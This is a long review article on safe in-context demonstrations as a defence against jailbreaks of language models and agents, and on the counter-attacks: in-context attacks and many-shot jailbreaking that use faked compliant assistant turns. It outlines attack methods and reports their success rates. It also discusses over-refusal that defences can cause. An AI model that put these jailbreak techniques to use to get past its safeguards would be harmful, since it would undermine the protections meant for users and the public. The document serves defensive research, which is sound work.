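# Safe in-context demonstrations as a defence for aligned language models, and the attacker's counter-examples

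## Examples in a prompt and who can write them

Safe in-context demonstrations are examples of refusal that a developer places in a language model's prompt. Each example pairs a harmful request with a reply that declines it. The model follows the pattern and becomes more likely to decline the next harmful request. The method adds only a few lines of text and needs no retraining. However, users also write part of the prompt, and they can add examples in which the assistant complies with such requests.

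A company might run a shopping assistant on a model it rents from another company. It writes a prompt that begins with an instruction to be polite and stay within the law, followed by an invented exchange in which a customer asks for [harmful request A] and the assistant apologises and declines. A real customer then sends a message that also contains an invented exchange, in which somebody asks for [harmful request B] and the assistant supplies [harmful answer B]. The message ends with the customer's actual request, [harmful request C]. The model receives all of this as a single text and has to continue it. The text contains one example of refusing, written by the company, and one of complying, written by a customer with the opposite aim.

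Researchers call each request and its reply a demonstration, or a shot. The company's pair is a safe demonstration, the customer's is a harmful one, and a prompt that contains both is a shared context. The developer is whoever assembles the prompt around the user's message. This may be the model's maker or, as here, a company building on the model.

### Aligned models and learning from examples

The company's model would probably refuse [harmful request C] even without the extra example, because its maker has aligned it. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, define an AI as aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless. Being harmless includes politely refusing to help with a dangerous act. They admit that the criteria can conflict, since helping one user may harm somebody else, and that views of what is harmful differ between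 people, cultures and settings. Makers now get most of this behaviour from fine-tuning, further training that adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output).

In-context learning adapts a model to examples in its prompt without changing its weights, so the adaptation lasts only as long as the examples stay in the prompt. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, write the prompt as a sequence [x₁, y₁, …, xₖ, yₖ, x], where each xᵢ is an input, yᵢ is its output, and the final x is a new input. The model infers a rule from the k pairs and applies it to the new input. Ordinarily the pairs all belong to one task, such as sorting product reviews into positive and negative. In safety demonstrations, the requests may concern quite different subjects from the user's, and the model carries over the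 manner of reply, either refusing or complying.

Askell and colleagues illustrate how this differs from training with a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model given the list in a prompt will assign a very high probability to 64 coming next. A model fine-tuned on the list will not assign 64 a high probability without that context, though it will quickly recognise the sequence if someone starts counting. In their notation, prompting with C gives P(X|C), the probability of a text X given C, while fine-tuning changes P(X), the probability of X in general.

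They had a practical reason to care, because safety fine-tuning was not yet routine in 2021 and they shaped their assistant with a prompt. It contained 14 fictional conversations, about 4,600 words in total, in which the assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate. Two team members wrote it ad hoc, before any of the tests existed. The team then wrote about 200 comparisons in which the model had to pick the better of two replies. The prompt raised accuracy, and accuracy with the prompt increased with model size. The prompt also made the models' text less toxic, according to an automated detector.

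None of the 14 conversations showed the assistant refusing anything, but the prompted models still did better on the comparisons about harm and often steered away from harmful behaviour in conversation. Askell and colleagues attribute this to the personality the prompt conveyed. If they are right, examples can change behaviour they don't demonstrate. That would help a developer with room for only two or three examples, but it is also a reason to worry about what examples of the opposite character might do.

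The method had costs. Small models wrote worse computer code with the prompt in place, apparently because it confused them, although the two largest models wrote better code. The prompt also took up more than half of the text that the models could handle at once. To get that space back, the team trained a copy of the model to behave without the prompt as the original behaved with it. They called this context distillation, and the training minimised

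L(θ) = D_KL( p₀(X|C) ‖ p_θ(X) ),

where p₀ is the original model, p_θ is the copy, and D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The copy came close. The contractors who compared the two preferred the prompted original only about 53% of the time. Askell and colleagues regarded prompting as a useful baseline and did not expect it to produce fully aligned behaviour. The in-context defence that Wei and colleagues later proposed returns to example dialogues, with two changes: the model has already had safety training, and the examples show refusals.

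### How messages become one text

Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers, explains that a chat model, like any other language model of its type, continues a sequence of tokens, the short chunks of text that it reads and writes. A chat template turns a list of messages, each with a role and some content, into that sequence. The usual roles are system (directions on how the model should act, normally at the start), user and assistant. The template joins the messages and adds special tokens to mark where a turn begins or ends and whose turn it is.

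Different models use different markers, even when they are fine-tuned from the same base model. Hugging Face compares two models fine-tuned from Mistral-7B. One template puts a marker at the start and end of each user message, and the other puts a marker with the speaker's role before every turn. A model that receives the wrong markers performs far worse. Many templates also add a last marker that opens the assistant's turn. Without it, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. OpenAI has a renderer that likewise turns messages into tokens for its gpt-oss models.

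For the shopping assistant, the model receives the company's instruction after a system marker, [harmful request A] after a user marker, the refusal after an assistant marker, and the real customer's whole message after another user marker. A final marker opens the assistant's reply. Templates like these format an assistant turn the same way whether the model generated it or a person typed it, and both kinds of demonstration rely on this.

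### Where a developer can put examples

A developer can put demonstrations in two places. One is the system message, where they appear as plain text. *Prompt engineering*, OpenAI's current API guide, recommends this placement for examples in general. OpenAI puts the developer's instructions in a separate developer message, and the guide suggests that this message contain the assistant's identity, rules, examples and background material, in that order. The sample prompts label one part of each example as a user's query and the other as the assistant's response. OpenAI's models give developer messages priority over user messages, under a framework that *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls the Chain of Command, so examples placed there are part of a message with more authority than anything a user writes.

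The developer can also put examples in the conversation itself, by inventing user and assistant turns and inserting them after the system message, as the shopping company did. OpenAI's *How to format inputs to ChatGPT models*, which dates from the period of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, calls these "faked example messages", and Microsoft also describes a series of example messages after the system role as a way to teach by example. Wei and colleagues put their safe demonstrations here, and they count it as an advantage that the developer doesn't have to change the system message. The defence takes very little programming. Floyed (2024), in *Source code for panda_guard.role.defenses.icl*, implements it with a function that keeps the system message first, inserts one harmful request with its refusal, and appends the rest of the conversation. If there is no system message, the function puts the pair at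 the beginning.

The model may mistake invented turns for things the user really said and refer back to them, which is worse when the invented request is harmful. To address the general problem, OpenAI's older guide suggested writing the examples as separate system messages named "example_user" and "example_assistant", so that the model can tell them from the live conversation. The labels inside a developer message serve a similar purpose.

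### What a user can write

A chat app user normally controls only the text of the user turn. The operator writes the system message, and the model writes the assistant turns. A user can still make up an exchange, as the customer in the example did, but the template wraps the entire message in a single user turn, so the lines given to the "assistant" are still part of the user's text.

A customer of the application programming interface (API), through which other software sends requests to a model, has far more freedom. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the interface keeps no record of a conversation by default, so the customer sends the full history with every request. Customers may write the earlier assistant messages themselves instead of using ones from Claude, Anthropic's model. Few-shot prompting with invented turns depends on this, but the same permission lets an attacker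 write a harmful demonstration as a genuine assistant turn, in the same form as any safe demonstration that a developer wrote as turns.

Prefilling lets a customer write the opening words of Claude's next reply, which Claude then continues. Models up to the Claude 4.5 generation accept a prefill, but later ones return an error if the last message is an assistant message. Assistant messages earlier in the conversation are still allowed. On its newer models, Anthropic also lets customers insert further system messages partway through the conversation, directly after a user turn, with the same authority as the one at the start. This could suit a developer who wants to place safe demonstrations late in a long conversation.

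Access also determines whether there is a shared context. An attacker who uses the shopping assistant has to contend with the company's safe demonstration, but one who rents the same model through the API writes the whole prompt and can leave that demonstration out. The only safe demonstrations would then be ones that the model's maker adds on its own side. Wei and colleagues print their harmful demonstrations as separate user and assistant turns, so their results bear most directly on attackers who have API access or run an open model themselves. The same examples may not be equally effective when pasted into a chat window.

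The length of the prompt used to limit how many examples anyone could include. OpenAI's older guide gives a maximum of 4,096 tokens for GPT-3.5 and 8,192 for GPT-4, enough for a modest number of examples. Its current guide gives maximums from a little over 100,000 tokens to a million. Developers have little use for that much room, but it allows many-shot jailbreaking, an attack that fills the prompt with tens to hundreds of harmful demonstrations.

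### Scoring attacks and refusals

The standard measure of these attacks and defences is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing. A human or automated judge decides which replies count as answers, and the choice of judge affects the rate.

The simplest way to judge an attack is to search the reply for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", and to count the attack as successful if none appear. The list that Wei and colleagues took over from earlier work has about thirty entries, some of them surprisingly broad, such as "illegal", "never" and "Hello!". This method would count a reply that gives full instructions and then warns that they are illegal as a refusal, and a harmless, rambling reply with none of the listed phrases as a successful attack. Safe demonstrations can also distort the results, because they teach the model phrases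 that are on the list. The sample refusal that Wei and colleagues print begins with an apology, and a model that copied the apology but then answered the question would be counted as having refused.

The alternative to phrase matching is a judge model, a second language model that reads the reply and decides whether it is harmful. Wei and colleagues used both methods on one set of requests and had people settle the cases where the two disagreed. This is more careful than phrase matching alone, but it still relies on the judge model being right when the two methods agree.

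The requests usually come from public benchmarks. AdvBench is a set of about 500 harmful requests. HarmBench, which was built to compare attack methods, has a wider mix of requests, including copyright violations, and its own judge model, fine-tuned from a version of Llama. When Wei and colleagues tested models with no attack, the open model Vicuna answered 1% of the AdvBench requests and 19% of the HarmBench requests, and GPT-4 answered 0% and 11%. Both the requests and the scoring differ (on HarmBench the researchers used only the judge model), so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to each. An ASR on one benchmark is therefore a poor guide to the ASR on the other.

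A model that refused every message would have an ASR of zero but be useless. The XSTest benchmark measures this failure, called over-refusal. It contains harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process, and unsafe requests for contrast.

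## Safe demonstrations supplied by the developer

The shopping company made up its example of a refusal. The in-context defence (ICD) of Wei and colleagues gets such examples from a model instead. The developer starts with a few harmful requests, which a public set such as AdvBench can supply, sends them to an aligned model with no attack attached, and records the refusals. Aligned models turn down most harmful requests that arrive in plain words, so the developer rarely has to write a reply by hand. The resulting pairs then go in front of every user query. If f is the original model, the defended model is

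g(x) = f([x₁, y₁, …, xₖ, yₖ, x]),

where the xᵢ are the collected requests, the yᵢ are the refusals, and x is whatever the user asks.

The procedure puts the same pairs before every query x without inspecting it, so a question about a late parcel follows the same refusals as a request for a weapon. This keeps the defence simple and fast, but it also exposes every user to any side effects.

The sample refusal in Wei and colleagues' paper apologises, then explains that what was requested is illegal and dangerous. They didn't compare different wordings, so it is unclear whether a refusal without the explanation would work as well. They used only one or two request-and-refusal pairs at a time, consistent with a theorem in the paper that a well-aligned model needs fewer examples to stay safe than to become harmful. Vicuna wrote the refusals used for all the models, including GPT-4, so only Vicuna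 was shown its own replies.

### Results on the models of 2023

Wei and colleagues tested the defence on three open models of about seven billion parameters (Vicuna, Llama-2-chat and Qwen) and on the June 2023 version of GPT-4. All four are now several generations old, so the results are best treated as historical.

They used three attacks. GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) uses a model's gradients to search for a string of characters that, when added after a harmful request, makes the model more likely to comply. The search needs the model's weights, but an attacker without them can run it on other models and hope the string also works on the target. PAIR doesn't need the weights. It uses a second language model to rewrite the request, read the target's reply and try again, here for 20 rounds. AutoDAN evolves a passage of text to go before the request, and it needs the target's token probabilities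 to tell which passages work better.

The rival defence was the self-reminder, an instruction in the system message to produce only safe content. The table shows attack success rates on AdvBench in per cent, averaged over three random draws of demonstrations.

| Attack | Model | No defence | Self-reminder | One safe demonstration | Two safe demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, transferred | Vicuna | 60 | 39 | 12 | 4 |
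| | Llama-2 | 21 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| | Qwen | 35 | 32 | 22 | 21 |
| | GPT-4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| PAIR | Vicuna | 59 | 50 | 51 | 48 |
| | Llama-2 | 26 | 25 | 16 | 2 |
| | Qwen | 43 | 34 | 14 | 12 |
| | GPT-4 | 20 | 16 | 8 | 2 |
| GCG, adaptive | Vicuna | 95 | 85 | 81 | 75 |
| | Llama-2 | 38 | 36 | 26 | 20 |
| | Qwen | 63 | 44 | 38 | 24 |
| AutoDAN, adaptive | Vicuna | 91 | 88 | 86 | 81 |
| | Llama-2 | 54 | 51 | 36 | 27 |
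| | Qwen | 55 | 53 | 47 | 23 |

Two demonstrations stopped nearly all transferred GCG strings on Vicuna and all of them on Llama-2. Those strings hardly worked on GPT-4 even without the defence, but PAIR succeeded 20% of the time, and the demonstrations reduced that to 2%. They also did at least as well as the self-reminder in every row of the table.

The result for Vicuna under PAIR is disappointing, as the attack's success rate fell only from 59% to 48%. One possible reason is that PAIR keeps rewording the request and has 20 chances to find a version that the examples don't cover, whereas a transferred string is fixed in advance. That can't be the whole explanation, because PAIR almost always failed against Llama-2 and GPT-4 when they had two examples. Wei and colleagues describe Vicuna as relatively weak, and examples of refusal may mainly strengthen a model's existing tendency to refuse.

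In the adaptive tests, Wei and colleagues kept the safe demonstrations in the prompt while GCG and AutoDAN searched, so the attacks could optimise against them. Even two demonstrations gave Vicuna little protection, and it still answered 75% of the requests under GCG and 81% under AutoDAN. The demonstrations protected the other two models better. On Qwen, they reduced GCG's success rate proportionally more in the adaptive test (from 63% to 24%) than in the transferred one (from 35% to 21%), so knowing the defence did not help the attacker equally against every model.

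The limits of these tests mostly favour the defence. The example requests and the test requests both come from AdvBench, so they resemble each other more than a real attacker's requests would resemble a developer's examples. Both adaptive attacks searched only for text to put around the request and stopped after 100 steps, though an attacker could continue. When Wei and colleagues let the attacker add harmful demonstrations instead, the defence still helped, but five or ten harmful demonstrations outweighed one or two safe ones.

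### Newer models and newer attacks

ICD's lead over the self-reminder has since shrunk. *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used both as baselines on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, with requests and a judge model from HarmBench. The team overlaps with the one that invented ICD, so it had no obvious reason to run ICD badly. Averaged over the three models, ICD cut the success rate of transferred GCG attacks from 34.9% to 9.9%, and the self-reminder cut it to 11.0%. PAIR's success rate fell from 33.3% to 21.5% with ICD and 21.9% with the self-reminder. Against TAP, a relative of PAIR that explores several rewordings at once, the self-reminder did slightly better, cutting the rate from 29.8% to 16.9%, compared with 17.9% for ICD. ICD still prevented a third or more of the attacks that would otherwise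 have succeeded, but the self-reminder did about as well with one instruction.

Chen and colleagues also tried attacks that the examples didn't anticipate. Skeleton Key, a jailbreak that Microsoft described in 2024, succeeded 53.4% of the time with no defence and 40.8% with ICD. On Qwen2.5, however, its success rate rose from 42.9% to 48.0% with ICD. That rise is about five extra answers out of roughly 100 test requests and could be chance, but there is no sign that ICD helped on this model.

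*When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven defences on six open models and counted how many of the plainly unsafe requests in XSTest each model accepted with no attack added. ICD reduced acceptance on DeepSeek-V2-Lite (18.1% to 13.0%), Phi-3.5-mini (31.5% to 26.0%) and, by one point, Llama-3.1-8B. Acceptance rose by only a few requests on Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2-7B, but the rise on Mistral-7B, from 28.0% to 35.0%, is harder to dismiss. This is odd because the demonstrations show the model refusing exactly this kind of request. The results suggest that whether a few refusals help depends a good deal on the model, and that a developer can't assume results from one model will hold for another.

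### Ordinary tasks and harmless requests

Wei and colleagues call ICD harmless, meaning that it does not make the model worse at ordinary work. They tested this on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, and MT-Bench, which scores how well a model follows instructions and how helpful its replies are. With two safe demonstrations, Vicuna fell from 70.3 to 69.8 on GLUE and from 6.68 to 6.59 on MT-Bench, while GPT-4 rose from 88.1 to 89.4 and from 8.89 to 9.24. They find the rise intriguing but do not explain it. Vicuna took about 2% longer to reply, and GPT-4 less than 1% longer.

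They also write that filters may reject harmless prompts and that ICD does not raise this concern. The two benchmarks can't support that claim. Few of their tasks sound dangerous, so an overcautious model could keep its scores on both and still refuse a harmless question such as how to kill a computer process. There is reason to expect some over-refusal from ICD, because the prompt contains refusals but no example of help, and nothing in it shows where refusing should stop.

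Ordinary benchmarks missed over-refusal with two other prompt-based defences, the self-reminder and RPO, which adds optimised text to the prompt. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tested both on diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage in steps instead of writing it word by word. With either defence, refusals averaged under 1% on standard benchmarks of reasoning, mathematics and coding. On XSTest, the undefended model's refusal rate was 12.22%, and the self-reminder raised it by 8.34 percentage points and RPO by 16.11. These figures can't stand in for ICD's, because neither defence uses examples and diffusion models may react differently, but they show that a test like GLUE can miss a large rise in refusals.

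The evidence on examples is more favourable, though less exact. Zhang, Chen and colleagues measured over-refusal on 1,000 ordinary user queries and the safe prompts in XSTest. They conclude that in-context defences usually balance safety and usability better than rule-based filters or methods that make the model scrutinise each request before answering. They also found that over-refusal, like safety, varies strongly between models.

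Longer sets of examples measurably lower performance on ordinary tasks. In *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026) put eight demonstrations of safe behaviour before every prompt to several models that read both images and text. The average score on standard benchmarks fell from 79.1 to 76.8 for Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, from 72.1 to 70.4 for the 8B version, and from 59.2 to 56.1 for the 2B version. They attribute the drops to an overloaded context. ICD, run as a separate baseline, lowered the 8B model's score by only half a point.

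Their remedy is to add the demonstrations selectively, using a separate detector that scores the risk of each prompt. Low-risk prompts go through unchanged, the highest-risk ones may get a direct refusal, and only those in between receive the demonstrations. On the 8B model, this left the average score at 71.5, and the success rate of text attacks on the SafetyBench requests was 24.4%, down from 36.5% when every prompt received the demonstrations. Some of that improvement must come from the detector, which can block the worst requests without the demonstrations.

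### Examples combined with a system prompt

A developer rarely relies on examples alone, because most applications also have a system message with instructions. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, tested how the two interact. They wrote one system prompt that gives the model a role, as a safe, helpful and harmless assistant, and another that gives it a task, to provide helpful, accurate and safe responses. They tested each prompt alone, with three ordinary questions and answers (one asks for the capital of France), and with three refusals of harmful requests. They call the last set "harmful" because of its requests, but this report classes them as safe demonstrations.

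The attacks used six ready-made templates. Three give the model an unscrupulous persona, and the others tell it to open its reply agreeably, forbid common refusal phrases, or disguise the request as poetry. Applying the templates to the 520 requests in AdvBench produces 3,120 prompts for each setting. A model, Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, judged whether each reply was safe. The table gives the percentage of safe replies under attack, followed by the change in percentage points when the examples were added to the system prompt. The averages in the last two rows are recalculated from the rows above.

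| Model | No defence | Role prompt | + ordinary examples | + refusals | Task prompt | + ordinary examples | + refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu-Embedded-7B | 84.3 | 94.9 | +4.3 | +3.9 | 96.0 | −1.9 | −3.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.6 | 98.8 | +1.0 | −1.9 | 93.1 | +4.7 | −10.7 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 86.5 | 95.5 | −0.4 | +2.2 | 92.7 | −9.7 | +0.1 |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | 79.0 | 94.6 | +0.6 | +4.5 | 96.5 | −21.2 | −13.6 |
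| Qwen3-8B-Think | 52.0 | 90.8 | −5.0 | −13.2 | 77.4 | −4.9 | −15.9 |
| Average, all five | | | +0.1 | −0.9 | | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| Average without Qwen3-8B-Think | | | +1.4 | +2.2 | | −7.0 | −6.9 |

Either system prompt on its own made every model safer, often by a wide margin. The examples helped much less, and in many cases they undid part of the gain. Adding the ordinary examples to the task prompt lowered Qwen-7B-Chat's safety rate by 21.2 points to 75.3%, which is below its rate with no defence. Llama-2 also ended up below its undefended rate with the ordinary examples. The refusal examples never pushed a model below its undefended rate, but adding them to the task prompt still reduced safety on four of the five models, so examples of refusal are not always harmless.

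Qwen3-8B-Think, Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode switched on, scored lower with the examples in all four combinations. Adding the refusals lowered its score by 13.2 points under the role prompt and 15.9 under the task prompt. Wang and colleagues suggest that each step of a long chain of reasoning gives an attack another chance to succeed. They tested only one reasoning model with examples, so the result is a reason for caution but doesn't show that reasoning models in general behave this way.

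The main reported result is that examples "enhance" role prompts, by an average of 2.0 points for ordinary examples and 2.2 for refusals, and degrade task prompts by 6.6 and 8.7. These averages aren't directly comparable, because only the task prompt averages include the reasoning model. With all five models included in both, the role prompt's gain nearly disappears for ordinary examples and becomes a loss of 0.9 points for refusals. With the reasoning model excluded from both, the role prompt gains 1.4 and 2.2 points, and the task prompt loses 7.0 and 6.9. The reported gain of 2.0 for ordinary examples can be reproduced only by also excluding Llama-2, which fell by 0.4.

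The contrast between the two prompts appears in both sets of models, so it is probably real. The evidence that examples help a role prompt is much weaker. Even on the favourable set, the gain is a point or two, on models that were already safe about 95% of the time. The size of the task prompt's loss also depends heavily on Qwen-7B-Chat. Without that model and the reasoning model, the average loss from ordinary examples is 2.3 points.

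Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment on three more sets of requests: HarmBench, SG-Bench and XSTest. Averaged over all four sets and all five models, adding ordinary examples to the role prompt reduced safety by 0.6 points and refusals by 0.9. Adding them to the task prompt reduced safety by 3.0 points and refusals by 4.0. The standard deviations range from 3.1 to 7.6 points, and each is larger than the corresponding average change. Leaving out the reasoning model turns the 0.6-point drop into a gain of about 0.8. With the task prompt, adding examples raised Qwen3-8B's safety on HarmBench from 84.8% to 93.2%, despite the average drop. XSTest can measure over-refusal, but the reported results don't show whether the examples caused it, because Wang and colleagues wrapped the requests in the same six attacks and gave each model's refusal rates without separating settings with examples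 from those without.

#### Why the explanation falls short

Wang and colleagues explain the contrast with two mechanisms. In their account, examples of an assistant behaving well give the model more evidence for the identity that a role prompt sets up, whereas they draw attention away from a task prompt. They state the second point as a theorem. A transformer, the type of network behind these models, distributes a fixed total of attention over the tokens in its context. If the instruction is L₀ tokens long and the examples add L_F tokens, the expected share that goes to the instruction is

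E[α_instr] = O( L₀ / (L₀ + L_F) ).

The share shrinks as the examples get longer, because every added token takes some of a total that always equals one.

This argument does not depend on what the instruction is about. A role prompt also has a length L₀, it is about as long as the task prompt in this study, and the same examples follow it, so the theorem predicts the same dilution for both. Wang and colleagues add that a role prompt is protected because it comes at the very beginning, where tokens attract extra attention, while examples push a task instruction towards the middle. But they define the order as system prompt, then examples, then query in every setting, so the task prompt also comes at the beginning.

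The theorem also predicts that longer examples should weaken the task prompt more, and Wang and colleagues point out that the refusals, which are longer, do so on average. On Llama-2 and Qwen-7B-Chat, however, the ordinary examples weaken it more. The researchers concede that their explanations remain hypotheses until someone examines the attention inside the models.

The wording of the prompts allows a simpler explanation. Both tell the model to refuse harmful requests, and they differ mainly in whether they open with "You are" or "Your task is". Because the study tested only one version of each, it can't separate the effect of a role from the effect of a particular sentence. Wang and colleagues recommend combining refusal examples with role prompts and not with task prompts. Their results support the advice against task prompts better than the advice for role prompts, and only for small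 open models given three examples. They didn't test the examples without a system prompt, so the study provides little evidence about ICD on its own.

### Examples retrieved for each query

ICD's fixed examples did little against Skeleton Key. Chen and colleagues first rewrote the requests in the examples in the form of Renellm, another jailbreak, which hides a harmful request inside an innocent-looking task. Skeleton Key still succeeded 42.5% of the time, no improvement over plain examples. This suggests that demonstrations of one attack don't teach a model to resist a different one. Chen and colleagues then replaced the fixed set with a search, which they call Safety Context Retrieval (SCR).

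SCR begins with a store of 50,000 plainly worded harmful requests, each paired with a refusal. A second model turns each request into a vector, a list of numbers, so that similar texts get similar vectors. When a query arrives, the same model converts it to a vector, and the system copies the requests with the closest vectors and their refusals, usually four pairs, into the prompt. When somebody discovers a new jailbreak, the developer applies it to a batch of harmful requests, pairs the results with refusals and adds them to the store. The protected model needs no retraining, and one store can serve several models.

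To simulate the days after a new attack is discovered, Chen and colleagues added 100 examples of each attack to the store and tested on 100 others. With SCR, Skeleton Key's average success rate fell to 20.4%, half the rate with fixed examples. Renellm's fell from 58.3% with no defence to 9.7%, compared with 20.3% under ICD. The success rate of a third attack, which translates the request into Marathi, fell from 13.3% to zero, compared with 1.7% under ICD. For Renellm and Skeleton Key, the search almost always found the right kind of example once the store held eight to sixteen of them. SCR also did better than ICD against attacks for which no special examples had been added. Transferred GCG succeeded 2.5% of the time under SCR and 9.9% under ICD, while PAIR succeeded 15.9% and 21.5% of the time, respectively. The success rate of an attack with 50 harmful demonstrations fell from 45.4% to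 7.4% under SCR and to 20.3% under ICD.

Retrieval worked better on some models than others, and Skeleton Key still succeeded against Qwen2.5 32.6% of the time. Some of the benefit may also come from the instructions to answer safely that surround the retrieved examples in the SCR prompt, especially as the self-reminder did nearly as well as ICD in several of the same tests. More importantly, somebody must notice an attack before the developer can add it. SCR shortens the time between discovery and protection, but attackers can still use methods that nobody has reported.

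SCR needs much more memory and running time than ICD. The retrieval model nearly doubles the memory requirement, from 30.3 to 59.5 gigabytes. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, total running time rose by about two thirds, from 48.9 to 81.4 seconds. Only 13.3 seconds of the increase came from the search, and the rest came from the longer prompts. The benchmark may partly explain the difference from ICD's 2%, since multiple-choice answers are short and reading the prompt takes up more of the time. Chen and colleagues call the increase manageable.

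Accuracy on ordinary tasks changed little on average. The mean MMLU score stayed at 63.3, and the mean on HumanEval, a programming test, rose from 64.4 to 68.0, although Llama-3.1's score fell by four points. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama-3.1 fell from 82.3 to 80.2, which Chen and colleagues mistakenly describe as an improvement, and Qwen2.5 fell by three points. None of these benchmarks tests over-refusal, which retrieval could make worse. Because retrieval selects the most similar harmful requests, a harmless question that sounds dangerous would add refusals of similar dangerous requests to the prompt. XSTest would be the obvious benchmark for checking this.

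*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) proposes SafeEnd, a single fixed demonstration that requires no search.

### Examples for agents that use a computer

An agent that operates a web browser can face threats from the pages it visits, not just from its user. A page may contain a fake pop-up, or a hidden form that asks for the user's personal details. Yang, Ci and Shou (2025), in *In-Context Defense in Computer Agents*, adapted safe demonstrations to this setting and tested them with GPT-4o. In their examples, the request is a harmless task with a screenshot that contains a trap. The reply points out the trap under a heading for risks and distractions, then takes the next step in the task. The agent learns to ignore part of the page while still completing the user's task.

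They supplied nine such examples, three for each type of attack. For two of the three agents they also added examples of normal pages, in which the agent notes that nothing is unusual and carries on. These show the agent when not to be suspicious, which ICD's prompt does not do because it consists of refusals.

The examples reduced the success rate of fake pop-up attacks from 58.3% to 5.1%. For three versions of an attack that injects deceptive elements into a page's code, the rate fell from between 41.5% and 42.7% to between 3.5% and 17.0%. Distracting advertisements, which had worked in 17.4% to 26.6% of cases, stopped working entirely. Written instructions were much less effective. Telling the agent to ignore pop-ups reduced the pop-up attack's success rate by only a relative 7.6%, and instructions made the injected elements more successful.

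The examples did little harm to the agent's performance on pages without traps. Success on the tasks used for the pop-up test rose from 40.3% to 45.8%, perhaps because the examples also showed the agent how to plan. Success on the steps used for the injection test fell from 87.7% to 84.8%.

Under attack, the agent completed 41.7% of its tasks when it was falling for pop-ups and 40.3% when it was avoiding them, so avoiding pop-ups didn't help it finish more tasks. For the injected elements, the share of successful steps under attack rose from just under half to between 66.7% and 81.9%. Yang and colleagues counted a step as successful if the agent decided that no safe action was available, so some of that rise may be steps the agent declined to take.

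The examples also combine a demonstration with written reasoning, and the defence worked better when the agent analysed the risks before planning its action. Each type of trap in the test had matching examples in the prompt, and the attackers did not redesign their traps to get past those examples. Yang and colleagues found that fewer than three examples were enough for a given type of attack, and they propose that developers update the set when new traps appear.

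## Demonstrations supplied by a user to undo safety training

In the in-context attack (ICA) of Wei and colleagues, an attacker uses the same prompt format as ICD but replaces the refusal after each harmful request with a compliant answer. Both methods rely on the model's tendency to follow examples in its prompt.

The attack also takes fewer attempts than GCG and PAIR, which make many for each request. An attacker can reuse one set of harmful demonstrations for any request and needs only one reply from the model. The demonstrations are ordinary prose, so a filter that catches GCG's strings by their improbable characters is unlikely to flag them.

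Harmful demonstrations, like safe ones, don't have to be about the same subject as the final request. This helps attackers, who usually lack the dangerous knowledge they want and so can't write a sample answer on that subject.

Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, tested whether the attack works when the demonstrations and the final request cover different subjects. They asked Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model from 2023, for deceptive content after showing it demonstrations from other categories of harm. A mixture of every category except deception worked about as well as demonstrations that included deception, but demonstrations of discriminatory content alone did not work. For most other kinds of request, leaving out the matching category weakened the attack, though it still grew stronger as the number of examples increased. One reading is that varied demonstrations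 show an assistant that will answer anything, while narrow ones show it answering a particular kind of question.

### Up to twenty demonstrations

Wei and colleagues tested the attack on the same four models as their defence. They drew 20 requests at random from AdvBench, paired them with compliant answers, and repeated the procedure three times. The table shows the average attack success rate in per cent. A dash means the examples did not fit in the model's context window, the maximum length of text it can handle.

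| Harmful demonstrations | Vicuna, AdvBench | Llama-2, AdvBench | Qwen, AdvBench | GPT-4, AdvBench | Vicuna, HarmBench | Llama-2, HarmBench | Qwen, HarmBench | GPT-4, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 19 | 3 | 9 | 11 |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 24 | 19 | 10 | 11 |
| 5 | 45 | 12 | 43 | 1 | 59 | 38 | 43 | 12 |
| 10 | 87 | 58 | 50 | 46 | 60 | 50 | 46 | 32 |
| 15 | 89 | – | 55 | 79 | 62 | – | 53 | 55 |
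| 20 | – | – | – | 81 | – | – | – | 65 |

These figures are out of date, but the differences between the models are still instructive. Vicuna answered 8% of the AdvBench requests with one demonstration and 87% with ten. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 answered only 1% with five demonstrations, but 46% with ten and 81% with twenty. A tester who stopped at five would have concluded that GPT-4 was immune. Qwen's rate rose quickly to 43% and then only slowly.

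Every model's highest rate was lower on HarmBench than on AdvBench. This may be because the demonstrations came from AdvBench and so resembled its requests more closely, but the benchmarks also differ in other ways. Even so, the 65% rate on GPT-4 was well above the 39% for PAIR and 43% for TAP in HarmBench's own tests.

Vicuna and Qwen had room for only 15 demonstrations and Llama-2 for 10, so their short context windows limited the attack.

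### Up to 256 demonstrations

Longer context windows removed that limit during 2023 and made many-shot jailbreaking possible. Anil and colleagues tested it with up to 256 demonstrations, according to *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), Anthropic's summary for general readers. The basic version of the attack requires API access.

The main test used four categories of requests that break the usage policies of large AI companies. The table shows the percentage of Claude 2.0's replies that were harmful.

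| Harmful demonstrations | Violent or hateful | Deceptive | Discriminatory | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| 16 | 0.0 | 5.9 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 32 | 3.9 | 18.4 | 8.2 | 11.7 |
| 64 | 13.7 | 36.7 | 33.2 | 31.3 |
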